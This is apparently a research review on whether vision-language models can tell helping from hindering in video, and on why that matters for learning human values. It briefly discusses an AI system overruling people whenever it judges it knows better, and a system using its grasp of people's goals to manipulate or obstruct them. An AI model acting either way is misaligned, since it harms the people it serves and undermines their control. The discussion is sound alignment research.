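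Xu and colleagues trained LaViLa further with wrong captions of this kind, and its score on verbs rose by 34 points. The same language model wrote the wrong captions for both the training and the test, so LaViLa may have learned some quirks of that model's writing. But LaViLa's score also rose from 80% to 91%, close to the human score of 92%, on a test that other researchers had built, which includes distinctions such as "pick up" versus "put down". The clips evidently contained enough information to identify the action, but the original training had done little to make LaViLa use it.

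The benchmark leaves out clips of people interacting with each other, so it doesn't show whether the same training would help models recognize one person pushing or pulling another. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026), a survey of first-person video models covering work up to July 2026, concludes that models are still more reliable at identifying objects than at interpreting actions and intentions. However, much of the work it reviews used older models.

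### Inferring intentions and taking another's viewpoint

Older models were surprisingly good at recognizing intentions when a single picture contained enough clues. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 models two tests in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*. IntentBench asks what someone intends in each of 100 pictures, many of them ambiguous everyday scenes. PerspectBench has 241 items adapted from Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child has to say what a landscape looks like from someone else's position. In the adapted version, a doll faces a group of cans, and the model has to work out what the doll sees.

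Every model beat chance (25%) on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to the human score, but no model beat chance (about 29%) on viewpoints. Larger models tended to score higher on intentions but not on viewpoints, and a model's score on one test barely predicted its score on the other.

The models did worse than chance on viewpoints, which poor vision alone doesn't easily explain, because a model that couldn't make out the cans should guess and be right about 29% of the time. Gao and colleagues think the models were choosing the camera's view, as young children choose the view they see themselves. Counting how many of the wrong answers showed the camera's view would test this directly.

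The gap between the tests may be partly due to their format. Pictures like those in IntentBench are probably common in training data, while dolls looking at cans are not. A model can also guess many intentions from the setting, without working out what the person knows or can see. For example, someone holding a kettle over a cup probably wants to pour.

Recognizing help sometimes requires tracking what each actor has seen. In the puppet show with the shelf, one dog had watched the tiger's attempts and the other had been off stage, so only the first was helping. A model that treats everything on camera as visible to every actor would not distinguish the two dogs.

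### Reading a cue in context

A smile usually means happiness, but a man smiling with tears in his eyes may be grieving. In *VIBE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser (2025) tried to isolate this kind of interpretation. They used television clips of under four seconds and told the model about a cue, such as a smile, that human annotators had confirmed was there. The model then chose between two interpretations of the cue. People got 92.5% right, and the best model, GPT-4o mini, got 75.3%.

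The researchers started with interpretations written by another vision-language model, InternVL2 26B. They added a wrong alternative to each interpretation that annotators judged correct, and a right alternative to each one that annotators judged incorrect. The alternative either named a different emotion or negated the original interpretation.

| Original interpretation | Alternative | GPT-4o mini | People |
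|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different emotion | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Right | Negation | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Wrong | Different emotion | 31.1 | 88.9 |
| Wrong | Negation | 17.3 | 81.8 |

*Percent correct*

When the original interpretation was wrong, GPT-4o mini and the other models usually chose it anyway. They seem to give a cue its most common meaning, whatever else is happening in the clip. A model that does this could easily mistake a mocking smile for encouragement, or a restraining arm around someone's shoulders for comfort.

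This apparent failure of reasoning may begin with vision. The question states that the man is smiling but doesn't mention his tears, so a model that fails to detect them has no evidence that he is unhappy.

The researchers also examined more than 1,200 cues that InternVL2 had reported in clips where it, or a language model using its descriptions, had misjudged the emotion. Annotators found that 27.3% of the cues were not in the video. Of the rest, 27.5% (about 20% of all cues) were misinterpreted, which left about 53% of all cues correct. The share of errors would probably be lower in clips not selected for mistakes.

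### Three levels of question about one clip

Scores from these tests are hard to compare because the tests use different clips and models. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, avoid this problem by asking several kinds of question about each clip. Their benchmark, NEST, has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of young children, mostly with caregivers. Each clip lasts about 12 seconds, and annotators labeled it without sound.

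Contextual questions cover the setting, the main activity and the child's age. Behavioral questions cover what someone is attending to, whether two people are attending to the same thing, and what happens at a given moment. Interpersonal questions cover how one person responded to another and what prompted the response.

| Percent correct | Contextual | Behavioral | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
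| People | 82.1 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 88.5 | 73.7 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.6 | 69.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.2 | 69.4 | 56.5 |

Huynh and colleagues report that models answer contextual questions well but do much worse on behavioral and interpersonal ones. Qwen3.5 27B is 6 points ahead of people on contextual questions, 19 behind on behavioral questions and 21 behind on interpersonal ones. Most of the gap therefore appears at the behavioral level, before the model has to explain why anyone did anything. GPT-5 mini is a little closer to people on interpersonal questions than on behavioral ones. Only Gemini falls much further behind people on interpersonal questions.

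Qwen3.5 27B was slightly better than people at naming what someone was attending to (92% against 89%), but much worse at judging whether two people were attending to the same thing (62% against 93%). Across all the models, typical accuracy on what happened at a given moment rose from about 44% for actions shorter than a second to 60% for those of five seconds or more. This matters for recognizing helping and hindering because a shove or a steadying hand can take less than a second.

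People were better at identifying how someone responded to an action (94%) than what had prompted a response (86%). Qwen3.5 27B was worse at identifying responses (58%) than causes (77%). Huynh and colleagues suggest that causes are easier because a response narrows down what came before it. If a child reaches for a toy, somebody probably offered it, whereas a child who is offered a toy could do many things. But the child's response is in the clip, so a model that saw it would not need to predict it. The difference suggests that the models were partly guessing from what usually happens.

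The models did use the video to some extent. Their accuracy fell by an average of 32% without it, while adding sound to the video raised accuracy by only about 1%. But when asked only whether one person had responded to another, they missed many real responses, detecting 54% to 57% of those between an adult and a child and only about 40% of those between two adults or two children. A model like this would often miss a child accepting help from another child.

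Further training on similar clips made Qwen3.5 9B's descriptions more specific, raising the share of annotated details it mentioned from 11% to 23%. For example, it learned to write that someone "points at a black bag" instead of "interacting". The training didn't help the larger 27B model, and the researchers don't think it fixed the underlying perception problems.

### Do models mis-see or mis-reason?

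Tests from late 2026 suggest that vision is now the weaker step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. We would expect this if the models lost details when they processed the image, since longer reasoning can't recover them.

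The 73% figure is a little less striking than it sounds, because 58% of the questions included an image. None of the categories covers social interaction.

Harder visual tests support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that three people all answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% within three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. People got 96.1% right, GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Both tests exaggerate the everyday gap between people and models, because *HumanSightBench* excludes questions that models already answered reliably and *An Exam for Active Observers* concentrates on tasks that require repeated looking. Still, the models that failed these tests are very good at reasoning about text, so a general weakness in reasoning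 is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence that models fail at the reasoning step comes mainly from older models. GPT-4o did poorly on the household scenes even with a correct list of the actions, but GPT-5.4 later did far better on them from text alone. Models seem to have become much better at reasoning about a written account of helping, but there is less evidence that they have improved similarly at seeing brief actions and shared attention.

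Accurate vision alone would not be enough, however. SocialGNN received the exact position of every shape and still classified a tug-of-war as teamwork. Visual errors and reasoning errors can also be hard to tell apart, because a model that processes a scene poorly may default to what usually happens. Its answer then looks like bad reasoning, when it may be a reasonable guess based on poor visual information.

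### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would give a model the same scene in three forms and ask the same question each time. Suppose a girl is trying to get a jar from a shelf, and a boy moves the jar closer to her.

- **Video.** The model sees the scene as a person would.
- **Accurate caption.** "The girl stretches toward the jar twice, and her hand stops short. The boy looks at her, then slides the jar toward her."
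- **Coordinates.** The model gets a list of where each head, hand and object was at every tenth of a second, and which way each person was looking.

| Video | Caption | Coordinates | Likeliest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Seeing what is in the video |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Turning movement into actions, or handling long lists of numbers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning about what happened |

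The scores would also give a rough idea of how much each problem matters. Suppose people get 95% right from either the video or the caption, while a model gets 60% from the video and 85% from the caption. Giving the model an accurate account of the events removes 25 points of its 35-point shortfall and leaves 10.

The caption is the hardest part to get right. It must not contain words such as "helps" or "blocks", which would give away the answer, and even "tries to reach" reveals what the girl wants. Whoever writes a caption also selects the events that matter, which is one reason captions gave language models an advantage over video models on filmed interactions. To find out whether a caption leaves out too much, researchers could show it to people who haven't seen the video. If they do worse than people who watched it, some of the model's errors may come from the caption. Adding irrelevant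 events to some captions would show whether the model can pick out the important ones.

The coordinates also need a check, because a model may fail simply by misreading them. It should first answer factual questions from them, such as who touched the jar first. Asking the same questions about the video would show whether the model had the facts right when it judged the boy's intention.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried something close to the caption condition. They had a vision-language model describe a speaker's face and body, then gave the description to GPT-4o mini to infer the emotion. Adding these descriptions to the transcript did not clearly improve GPT-4o mini's answers. But the descriptions contained the first model's mistakes, so a wrong answer could have come from either vision or reasoning. Having people correct the descriptions first would remove that ambiguity.

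Simulated scenes would be the easiest place to start, since the program that makes the video already has the coordinates and could write a plain caption from its record of events. For real people, motion-capture recordings like those used to make the point-light clips would provide joint positions, but researchers would have to record gaze separately.

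## Why does this ability matter for learning values by watching people?

A system that acts on people's behalf has to know what they want, and few people could write that down completely. In value learning, the system instead infers what people want or consider good from what they do and say. Much of the research on learning from behavior concerns one person pursuing a goal. Helping and hindering provide additional information about how much people care about one another, but only if the system can tell the two apart.

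### Working backward from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system learns behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) developed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with someone's behavior and looks for the reward function that the behavior maximizes.

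Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. Someone who walks to a café every morning may want coffee, company or exercise. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behavior from worse alternatives. Watching the person in other situations also helps. If they keep going to the café after it stops selling coffee, coffee wasn't their main reason for going.

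Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot shouldn't just adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. They propose what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the preferences that determine it. The robot must therefore learn those preferences to do well, and the person benefits from making them easy to learn.

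One of their examples shows why this differs from just watching. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. Seeing this, a robot that knew only that the two values add up to 1 would infer that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the person, while 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which is worth 0.04 less to them than two paperclips but leads the robot to make 50 of each.

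*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) develops this idea for robots that have to work out their response while assisting. Such a robot treats a person's actions as cues chosen partly to inform it. That makes sense when the person knows a robot is learning from them, but much less for ordinary video, because a man carrying his neighbor's shopping isn't trying to teach anyone watching.

### What an act of help adds

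We can learn something about a woman's taste in drinks by watching her make herself coffee, but if she gets up early to make it for a sick neighbor, we learn something about how she values the neighbor. The effort she makes lets us quantify this.

In the utility formula with the social weight α, helping is worthwhile when α times the recipient's benefit exceeds what the actor gives up. Suppose the woman values her neighbor's time at α times her own. If she spends 10 minutes on an errand that saves him 40, α must be above 0.25. If she then refuses to spend 30 minutes to save him another 40, α must be below 0.75. As with the pushes on the hill, a favor that requires no sacrifice is less informative.

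These limits assume that she chooses consistently and gets nothing else out of the errand. If she expects a favor in return, her α could be zero. Real choices are also noisy, so a learner would treat each one as uncertain evidence.

Hindrance works the same way with the sign reversed. If she spends 10 minutes on something that makes him lose 40, and has nothing else to gain from it, α must be below −0.25.

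### Learning a commonsense moral theory

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) shows how a learner could build a general account of whom people care about from many such choices. Learning a separate α for every pair of people would take far too long and would not cover strangers. The paper's learner instead assumes that people give weight to six kinds of relationship: oneself, kin, one's own group, people who return favors, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone.

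An actor's utility combines its own welfare with other people's:

utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × sum of (α for each other person × that person's welfare)

γ is the share of weight that doesn't go to oneself. A person's α is the sum of the weights on every relationship that applies to them, plus any special attachment.

Suppose a man puts a weight of 0.4 on himself, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on his group, 0.1 on everyone and nothing on the other two. His γ is 0.6. His sister, who belongs to his group, gets an α of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, while a stranger from another group gets 0.1. He can now give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30:

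| Recipient | Change in his utility | Does he help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | −0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 30 = 6.8 | Yes |
| Stranger | −0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = −2.2 | No |

He would help the stranger only if the benefit were more than about 67.

The learner runs this calculation backward with Bayes' rule, much as an observer of the hill scene does. It also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so what it learns about some members gives it a first guess about the rest. Once it has inferred that a man gives a lot of weight to kin, it can predict how he will treat a cousin who does not appear in its data.

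Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. In some choices, an agent could give up some of its own reward to give another agent a larger benefit, as in the example. In others, it decided which of two agents would receive a benefit, without giving up anything itself. No two choices were alike. The learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own relatives and group. It soon had good estimates of those agents' weights, but its estimates for the other group remained quite uncertain.

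The simulation shows that choices like these contain enough information to recover the weights, at least when the learner's assumptions about the agents are correct. It doesn't show that people learn this way, because no people took part. The learner was also given everyone's exact gains and losses and their family relationships, so the simulation doesn't test recognition. A system learning from kitchen video would have to work out that an act had benefited someone, and by how much.

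The simulated choices also leave out hindering. No agent could give up anything to make another worse off, and the weights that agents place on one another run from 0 to 1. If someone went to trouble to harm a rival, the best explanation available to this learner would be that the person didn't care about the rival and had made a mistake. A learner for real footage would need to allow negative weights.

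### What happens when the learner misreads an act

The woman in the earlier example spends 10 minutes on something that sets her neighbor back 40 minutes. If the learner thinks she saved her neighbor 40 minutes, it concludes that α is above 0.25 when it is really below −0.25. If it keeps misreading her behavior this way, more footage of the same behavior makes things worse, because it counts each hostile act as further evidence of kindness.

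Misjudging the actor can also lead the learner to misjudge the recipient, because inverse planning infers the actor's attitude and the recipient's goal together. If Dan keeps hiding Ana's keys in a drawer to make her late, and the learner takes him for a friend who is tidying up, it may conclude that Ana likes her keys in the drawer. A household robot that learned from these scenes would then put her keys there too, even though its only aim was to help her.

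Gemini 1.5 Pro made this kind of error when it took false directions for help in the household scenes.

The parent who grabs a child running after a ball creates a different problem. Suppose the ball is worth 1 to the child, and running into the road carries a 1% chance of an injury worth -1,000, which is an expected loss of 10. Stopping the child means losing the ball but avoiding that expected loss, so the child is better off by 9 on average. If a learner counts only the ball, the parent appears to be making an effort to leave the child worse off, which suggests a negative α.

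If the learner treats this restraint as an example of how not to behave, it will learn to let people pursue whatever they want at the moment. A robot with that rule might hand a knife to a toddler who is reaching for it. But if the learner counts every restraint as help, it may learn that it can overrule people whenever it thinks it knows what is good for them, which could be more dangerous in a powerful system.

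Recording the child's goal and the child's welfare separately avoids both mistakes. The learner also needs to see the parent in other situations. A parent who lets the child chase the same ball across a park but not into traffic is evidently responding to the danger, not trying to keep the child from the ball.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Even a learner that sees every act correctly has to assume something about how people turn their wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this connection a planner, which takes a reward function and produces behavior, including the person's usual mistakes. The learner sees only the behavior, so it has to infer the planner and the reward function together.

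Learning values by watching people is hard because any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. A man who carries his neighbor's bags upstairs may want to help and be good at choosing actions that help, or he may want the neighbor to struggle and always choose the action that serves that wish worst. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so we can't tell which is true by watching him longer.

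In the formula for the actor's choices, the probability of an act depends on exp(β × utility), where β is positive for an actor who tends to choose well. Reversing the sign of both β and the utility leaves their product unchanged, so a well-meaning actor with a β of 2 behaves exactly like a malicious one with the opposite utility and a β of −2.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that preferring simpler theories doesn't solve the problem. The reversed account is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd accounts, such as one where the man has no preferences and just happens to act this way, are probably simpler than the sensible one. A sensible account has to describe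 human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

To learn values by watching people, a model needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

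As the researchers acknowledge, this result doesn't make value learning hopeless. Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out a person who always acts against their own goals. It is harder to decide which mistakes to allow for, because someone who makes things worse may have been trying to help.

### What people do and what they approve of

People often act in ways they consider wrong. They walk past someone who needs help, or favor a friend when they should be fair. A learner that copies what people usually do will copy these acts too, even if it has recognized each one correctly.

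Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues partly address this by treating inferring other people's values and adopting them as separate steps. Their learner first estimates each agent's weights, then moves its own weights closer to those of the agents it values. A learner strongly attached to its caregiver ends up with the caregiver's values, while one with a weaker attachment ends up nearer to the average of its group. The same process can spread the values of a moral leader or a demagogue, depending on whom the learner starts out valuing.

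The learner can also revise its weights when they conflict with its feelings about a particular person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with. In one simulation, a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to someone besides their caregiver. Concern for people in general outweighed concern for kin and group after three generations when these attachments formed at random, and after about ten when agents mostly met their own group. The researchers warn that values learned from limited observation may reflect group biases. Training videos that show mainly one kind of community could have a similar effect.

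People's judgments are another source of evidence, since people praise acts they don't always perform and blame acts they don't always avoid. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used human moral judgments, not everyday behavior, to build a model for autonomous vehicles. Judgments can be biased or insincere too, but they are closer to what a learner needs if it aims to act as people think it should.

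People also want different things, so helping one person may mean hindering another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. People first show what they like by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximize their total reward. This gives them a reason to exaggerate. For example, someone who mildly prefers tea might refuse coffee so that the robot makes only tea. But that person then has to go without coffee, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far such sacrifices discourage misleading choices.

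### Do language models already know this from text?

Text contains far more explicit moral guidance than video does. In novels, advice columns and court judgments, people say what they approve of and why, while a recording of someone walking past a beggar contains no such explanation. A language model may therefore have learned most of the relevant norms before it is trained on any video. This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems must learn their values mainly by watching people.

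But a system that acts among people has to apply those norms to what it sees. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 scenes in a simulated world. A model received a first-person view and an ordinary task, such as reaching a building across the road, and had to plan a series of actions. It could complete each task either by following an unstated norm, such as using the crosswalk, or by breaking it.

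GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the prompt stated the rule, they followed it in 63.8%. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of information:

| Added to the view and the task | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a large collection | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
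| A broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| A hint from a small model that saw the scene | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| A written description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

*Percent of scenes, Gemini 3 Pro*

The written description helped almost as much as stating the norm, even though it didn't mention the norm. Gemini evidently already encoded many of the norms but failed to connect them with the scene. Adding more norms as text made little difference.

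The comparison is limited because a person chose which facts to describe, and picking out the crosswalk from everything else in view is much of the task. The researchers also didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so better retrieval might have helped more. Few of the tasks involve helping. Companies have since released stronger models. Some scores depend on how a model interprets its instructions. For example, without a reminder, none of the three models ever washed the dishes it had used, but they may have taken the task literally.

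Judging other people's behavior is a separate skill. *VideoNorms* (2025) tests whether video-language models can recognize when people in a video follow or violate norms in two cultures, which requires interpreting both speech and nonverbal cues.

Recognizing help from video therefore seems more important for applying values than for learning them. A model can learn from text that it should help someone who is struggling, but this knowledge is of little use if it can't tell who is struggling or what they are trying to do.

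### Robots that decide when to help

Recent work on learning rewards from video is mostly about tasks, not relationships between people. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys models that score a robot's progress on a task. Another survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), includes TimeRewarder, which learns from passive videos by estimating how far apart in time two frames are. A reward like this could show that a jar is nearly open, but not whether someone is opening it to help a friend or to steal what is inside.

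Robots that help without being asked have to infer more than robots that respond to requests. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes two main approaches. Some robots infer the person's goal and plan how to serve it, but they need a complete list of possible goals and ignore habits, such as having coffee at eight. Others learn what the person usually does next and do it for them, without working out why the person does it. Such a robot might make the usual coffee for someone who has just said they are trying to sleep.

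The robot in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) watches for changes a person makes to a table and infers from them what the person intends. It can then decide whether to step in and what to do.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, trained a system called ProAgent on 20,258 videos to decide when to step in. An automated process used the whole video to mark when help would be useful, but the system itself saw only what had happened so far. In the main test, researchers scored it on F1, which is high only if a system catches most of the right moments and rarely responds at the wrong ones:

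| F1 score (%) | Told what to help with | Told only its general role |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 42.4 | 33.5 |
| Claude | 36.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-6 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemini | 31.6 | 22.6 |

All four did worse when they had to infer what someone needed. The general-purpose models also took about 15 to 20 seconds to respond, compared with about one second for ProAgent, so some of their misses were probably due to slowness rather than poor judgment.

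In 60 further cases with a small robot, ProAgent completed more of the required assistance than GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5 did. In one recorded scene, a person sits down holding their lower leg, and the robot comes over and stays nearby. The scores measure whether the system did what the researchers specified, not whether anyone was better off. Yang and colleagues note that inferring a need doesn't give a robot permission to act on it. For example, someone struggling with a jar may prefer to open it alone.

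### Recognizing help without wanting to help

A system could estimate everyone's goals and social weights perfectly and still use the estimates to hinder them, much as a con artist exploits knowledge of what people want. For example, a program that scores how much each action would help someone can choose the action with the highest score or the one with the lowest. The estimates therefore don't determine the system's own α.

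In an assistance game, the designers make the person's reward the robot's only objective, so recognizing helping and hindering makes the robot more useful. Without such an objective, the same skill could make a system better at manipulation, because knowing what a person is trying to do also means knowing how to obstruct them.

Most vision-language models aren't trained by playing assistance games, so researchers have to examine what these models do as well as what they recognize. The results from Zhao and colleagues show that a model can recognize which norm applies and still act wrongly. Without a reminder of the rule, the most common error was failing to identify the relevant norm, which happened in 47.3% of trials. Stating the rule cut this to 12.5%, but the share of trials in which a model sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

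Some of those errors may reflect poor planning rather than indifference to the norm. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the model for a plan that satisfies both the goal and the norm. If it can produce one but still cuts through the queue when nobody mentions queuing, a lack of planning ability doesn't explain the error.

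## How could failures be measured?

A model can label most clips correctly without recognizing help. For example, a model that labels every upward push as help will do well on the classic hill films, where the helper pushes up and the hinderer pushes down. Matched pairs can expose this kind of shortcut. The two clips in a pair differ only in the fact that decides whether the act is help or hindrance, so a model that misses that fact will label both clips the same way.

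### Six facts to change

| Fact that changes | One clip | The other clip | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's goal | The actor pushes up a climber who wants the top | The actor pushes up a climber who wants the valley | Upward motion means help |
| Whether the recipient is an agent | The actor pushes a struggling climber | The actor pushes a ball | Contact means help |
| Whether the act succeeds | The actor pulls at a stuck lid and it opens | The actor pulls at a stuck lid and it stays shut | A happy ending means help |
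| Whether the actor meant it | The actor sees someone jumping for a toy and knocks it down for them | The actor knocks the toy down while passing | A happy ending means help |
| What the actor believed | The actor sees the milk leave the fridge, then sends someone there for it | The actor misses this and gives the same directions | A bad ending means hindrance |
| Whether goal and welfare diverge | A mother stops a child from chasing a ball across a lawn | She stops the child from chasing it into traffic | Restraint means ill will |

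The test needs to include recipients with different goals. The hill pair detects a model that relies on upward motion, but not one that labels a push as helping whenever it continues the climber's own movement. A sliding wall would detect both. If the actor slides a wall from the left doorway to the right one, opening the left and closing the right, the same act helps a recipient who has been trying to get through on the left and hinders one who has been trying on the right.

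A third version would test whether a model mistakes moving together for teamwork, as SocialGNN did with the tug-of-war. In two clips, the actor pulls the recipient in a cart to the red corner. The recipient had earlier tried to reach that corner in one clip and the blue corner in the other. The two travel together in both clips, but the actor takes the recipient where it wants to go in only one of them.

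An actor's intention is the same whether the act succeeds or fails. The test therefore needs separate questions about what the actor was trying to do and whether the act made a difference. It also needs hinderers who fail. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, 2018) used all four combinations in a puppet show about a box with a toy inside. A helper either got the box open or failed to, and a hinderer jumped on the lid and either kept it shut or failed to.

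A model that judges only by whether the box ends up open would correctly classify the successful helper and the successful hinderer, the two characters in most infant studies. But it could not tell a failed helper from a successful hinderer, because the box stays shut in both cases. Three- and four-year-olds, by contrast, judged the puppet with the kinder intention to be nicer, even when it failed to help and the box opened despite the other puppet's attempt to hinder.

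Adults also recognize failed help easily. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions when Inferring Others' Social Preferences* reports that all ten adults who described an animation of failed help on a hill used the word "help" or "helper".

The pair of clips about belief resembles a study in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, in which 15-month-olds watched agents who had true or false beliefs about how their actions would affect someone in need of help. The pair about the mother and child again needs two questions, because the mother stops the child from getting the ball in both clips and only her reason differs.

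Conversely, help with a person's goal can fail to improve their welfare. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* describes three experiments in which children who received unrequested help felt less competent and liked the task less. A clip of someone finishing a child's puzzle might therefore show help with the goal that does the child little good, but viewers can't see that from the puzzle.

Some pairs of scenes will be hard for people too, so each pair needs its own human baseline. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) compared an actor who removed an obstacle from the recipient's path with one who removed an obstacle that was not in the way. Three-year-olds could say who had helped. Twelve-month-olds who had earlier seen the actor help looked at both acts for about the same time (16.4 and 15.9 seconds),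 so they gave no sign of expecting the useful one.

### Keeping everything else the same

Filming two clips that differ in only one fact is hard. One solution is to put the difference early and use the same frames for the rest. In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs this way to test memory for earlier events. Both clips in a pair come with the same question, but the correct answers differ because the earlier events differ. A test of helping would first show the recipient's attempts, which would differ between the clips, and then show the same act in both.

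Yang and colleagues also checked whether models were using the right evidence. For 175 pairs, they covered either the part of the picture that decided the answer or an equally large part elsewhere. One model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, solved 82.9% of the original pairs, 81.7% with the irrelevant part covered and 12.0% with the decisive part covered. Covering the climber's eyes and early attempts would be a similar check. If the model's answers didn't change, it must have been relying on other evidence.

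With footage of real people, researchers can edit one clip to make the other, but a model might react to traces of the editing. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, addressed this problem in videos of road accidents. She erased the road user who caused the danger from one copy and only changed that road user's color in another, so both copies were edited. Just before impact, six models gave warnings 16 to 62 percentage points less often when the road user was erased.

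The questions also need checking. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) estimates that 30–50% or more of performance on video benchmarks can come from clues in the language. To test for this, researchers can ask the same questions with a blank video and offer "cannot determine" as an option. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people chose that option every time for blank videos and 96% of the time for unrelated ones.

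### Scoring pairs

The model should see the two clips in each pair separately and get credit only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing between two labels is right half the time on each clip, so it scores 25% on pairs. Always giving the same answer scores zero. When "neither" is also an option, as it must be for the ball, random guessing scores about 11%.

Accuracy on individual answers can hide a complete failure. When Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-VL-8B only the last four frames of each clip, which were identical within a pair, it got 42% of the answers right but solved no pairs.

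They also split the pair score into two parts:

pair score = share of pairs with two different answers × share of those pairs with both answers right

The best system designed for live video gave the two clips different answers in 57.1% of pairs and got both right in 86.0% of those, for a pair score of 49.1%. When it failed, it had usually given both clips the same answer. In a test of helping, that would suggest that the model had missed or ignored the deciding fact. If it distinguished the clips but swapped the answers, it might be confusing the actor with the recipient. Presenting the failed pairs again as captions and coordinates would help locate the error.

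### What tests built on pairs have found

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use pairs, though none of the three in this table is about helping:

| Percent of pairs solved | What differs within a pair | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs (June 2025) | Physical events | 25 | 40.2 | 92.9 |
| *TimeBlind* (February 2026) | Timing or manner of events | 25 | 60.2 | 98.8 |
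| *TwinPast* (October 2026) | Earlier events | 17.8 | 91.4 | 88.3 |

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) reports the score of 40.2% for the best model with downloadable weights at the time. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that newer models have raised the score to 58.1%.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs such as someone shaking a cup and someone holding it still. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.2% of individual answers right but solved only 60.2% of pairs. Force can distinguish a steadying hand from a shove, but GPT-5 did worse on speed, force and similar qualities than on events. It got every answer right for 32.4% of the items about those qualities, compared with 58.3% of the items about events.

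The newest models may have closed much of this gap. Gemini 4 Argon solved 91.4% of the pairs in *TwinPast*, slightly more than people who could replay the videos. But remembering which event came first is easier than inferring what somebody wanted, so this result mainly shows that matched pairs in general are no longer too hard for models.

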